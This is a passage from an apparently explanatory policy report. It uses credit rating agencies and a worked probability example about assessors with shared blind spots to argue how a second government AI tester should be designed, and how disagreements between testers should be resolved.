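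This result does not hold for every pair of agencies. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the corporate bond ratings of the three large agencies with those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it reversed its changes more often.

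A rating paid for by investors is therefore not necessarily better. An investor who already has a rating from S&P might still learn something from Egan-Jones, because an agency that updates its ratings often may report trouble that a slower one is waiting to confirm. Frequent updates also produce more false alarms. Neither study tests whether an investor-paid agency would have recognized the danger in mortgage CDOs.

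### Three assessors with a shared blind spot

In this report's own example, which uses invented numbers, each assessor has a 0.1 probability of missing a serious problem. If three assessors' misses are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.001.

Now suppose that half of each assessor's misses come from one shared cause, such as a mistaken belief about house prices. The shared cause is present with probability 0.05, and then everyone misses the problem. Otherwise each assessor misses it independently with probability q. To keep each assessor's total at 0.1, q has to satisfy

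0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.1,

so q is about 0.053. The probability that all three miss the problem is 0.05 + 0.95 × q³, or about 0.05. That is fifty times the figure for independent assessors.

| Number of assessors | All miss, independent | All miss, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.050 |

The second assessor cuts the risk almost in half, but the third reduces it very little, and adding more assessors with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 0.05. Replacing the third assessor with one that is no more accurate but does not share the blind spot lowers the probability that all three miss the problem to 0.053 × 0.1, or about 0.005.

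The example assumes that somebody acts if only one assessor finds the problem. That assessor's finding makes no difference if users follow the majority or whichever assessor they like best.

### A second AI tester

A second AI tester is useful to the extent that its methods, data and incentives differ from the first one's. CAISI and UK AISI do not compete for developers' fees, so having both should not weaken standards in the way Becker and Milbourn describe. That risk would be greater with licensed private verifiers that had the same few clients. Two public testers could still miss many of the same problems if they used the same benchmarks and AI graders. A more useful second tester might study what attackers do with released models, or let its experts choose their methods without seeing the first tester's results.

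The second tester also needs the model early enough to find problems, and the American request to test before Britain would have made that harder. And someone must be obliged to act when the two testers disagree. Developers let governments test their models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that gets a reassuring result from one tester and an alarming one from the other may go ahead anyway.

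Requiring every tester to approve a model would be a crude solution. If each of three testers wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will object to 27% of safe models. Developers and officials would soon look for ways around such a rule. A better rule would require an investigation when two testers disagree. Before the model's release, a named official could have to get the testers to compare their evidence, order a repeat of the disputed test, and record why they accepted one result over the other. If Moody's had been under a similar duty in February 2007, it would have had to explain in writing why new CDOs still deserved AAA when the cost of insuring the bonds inside them had soared.
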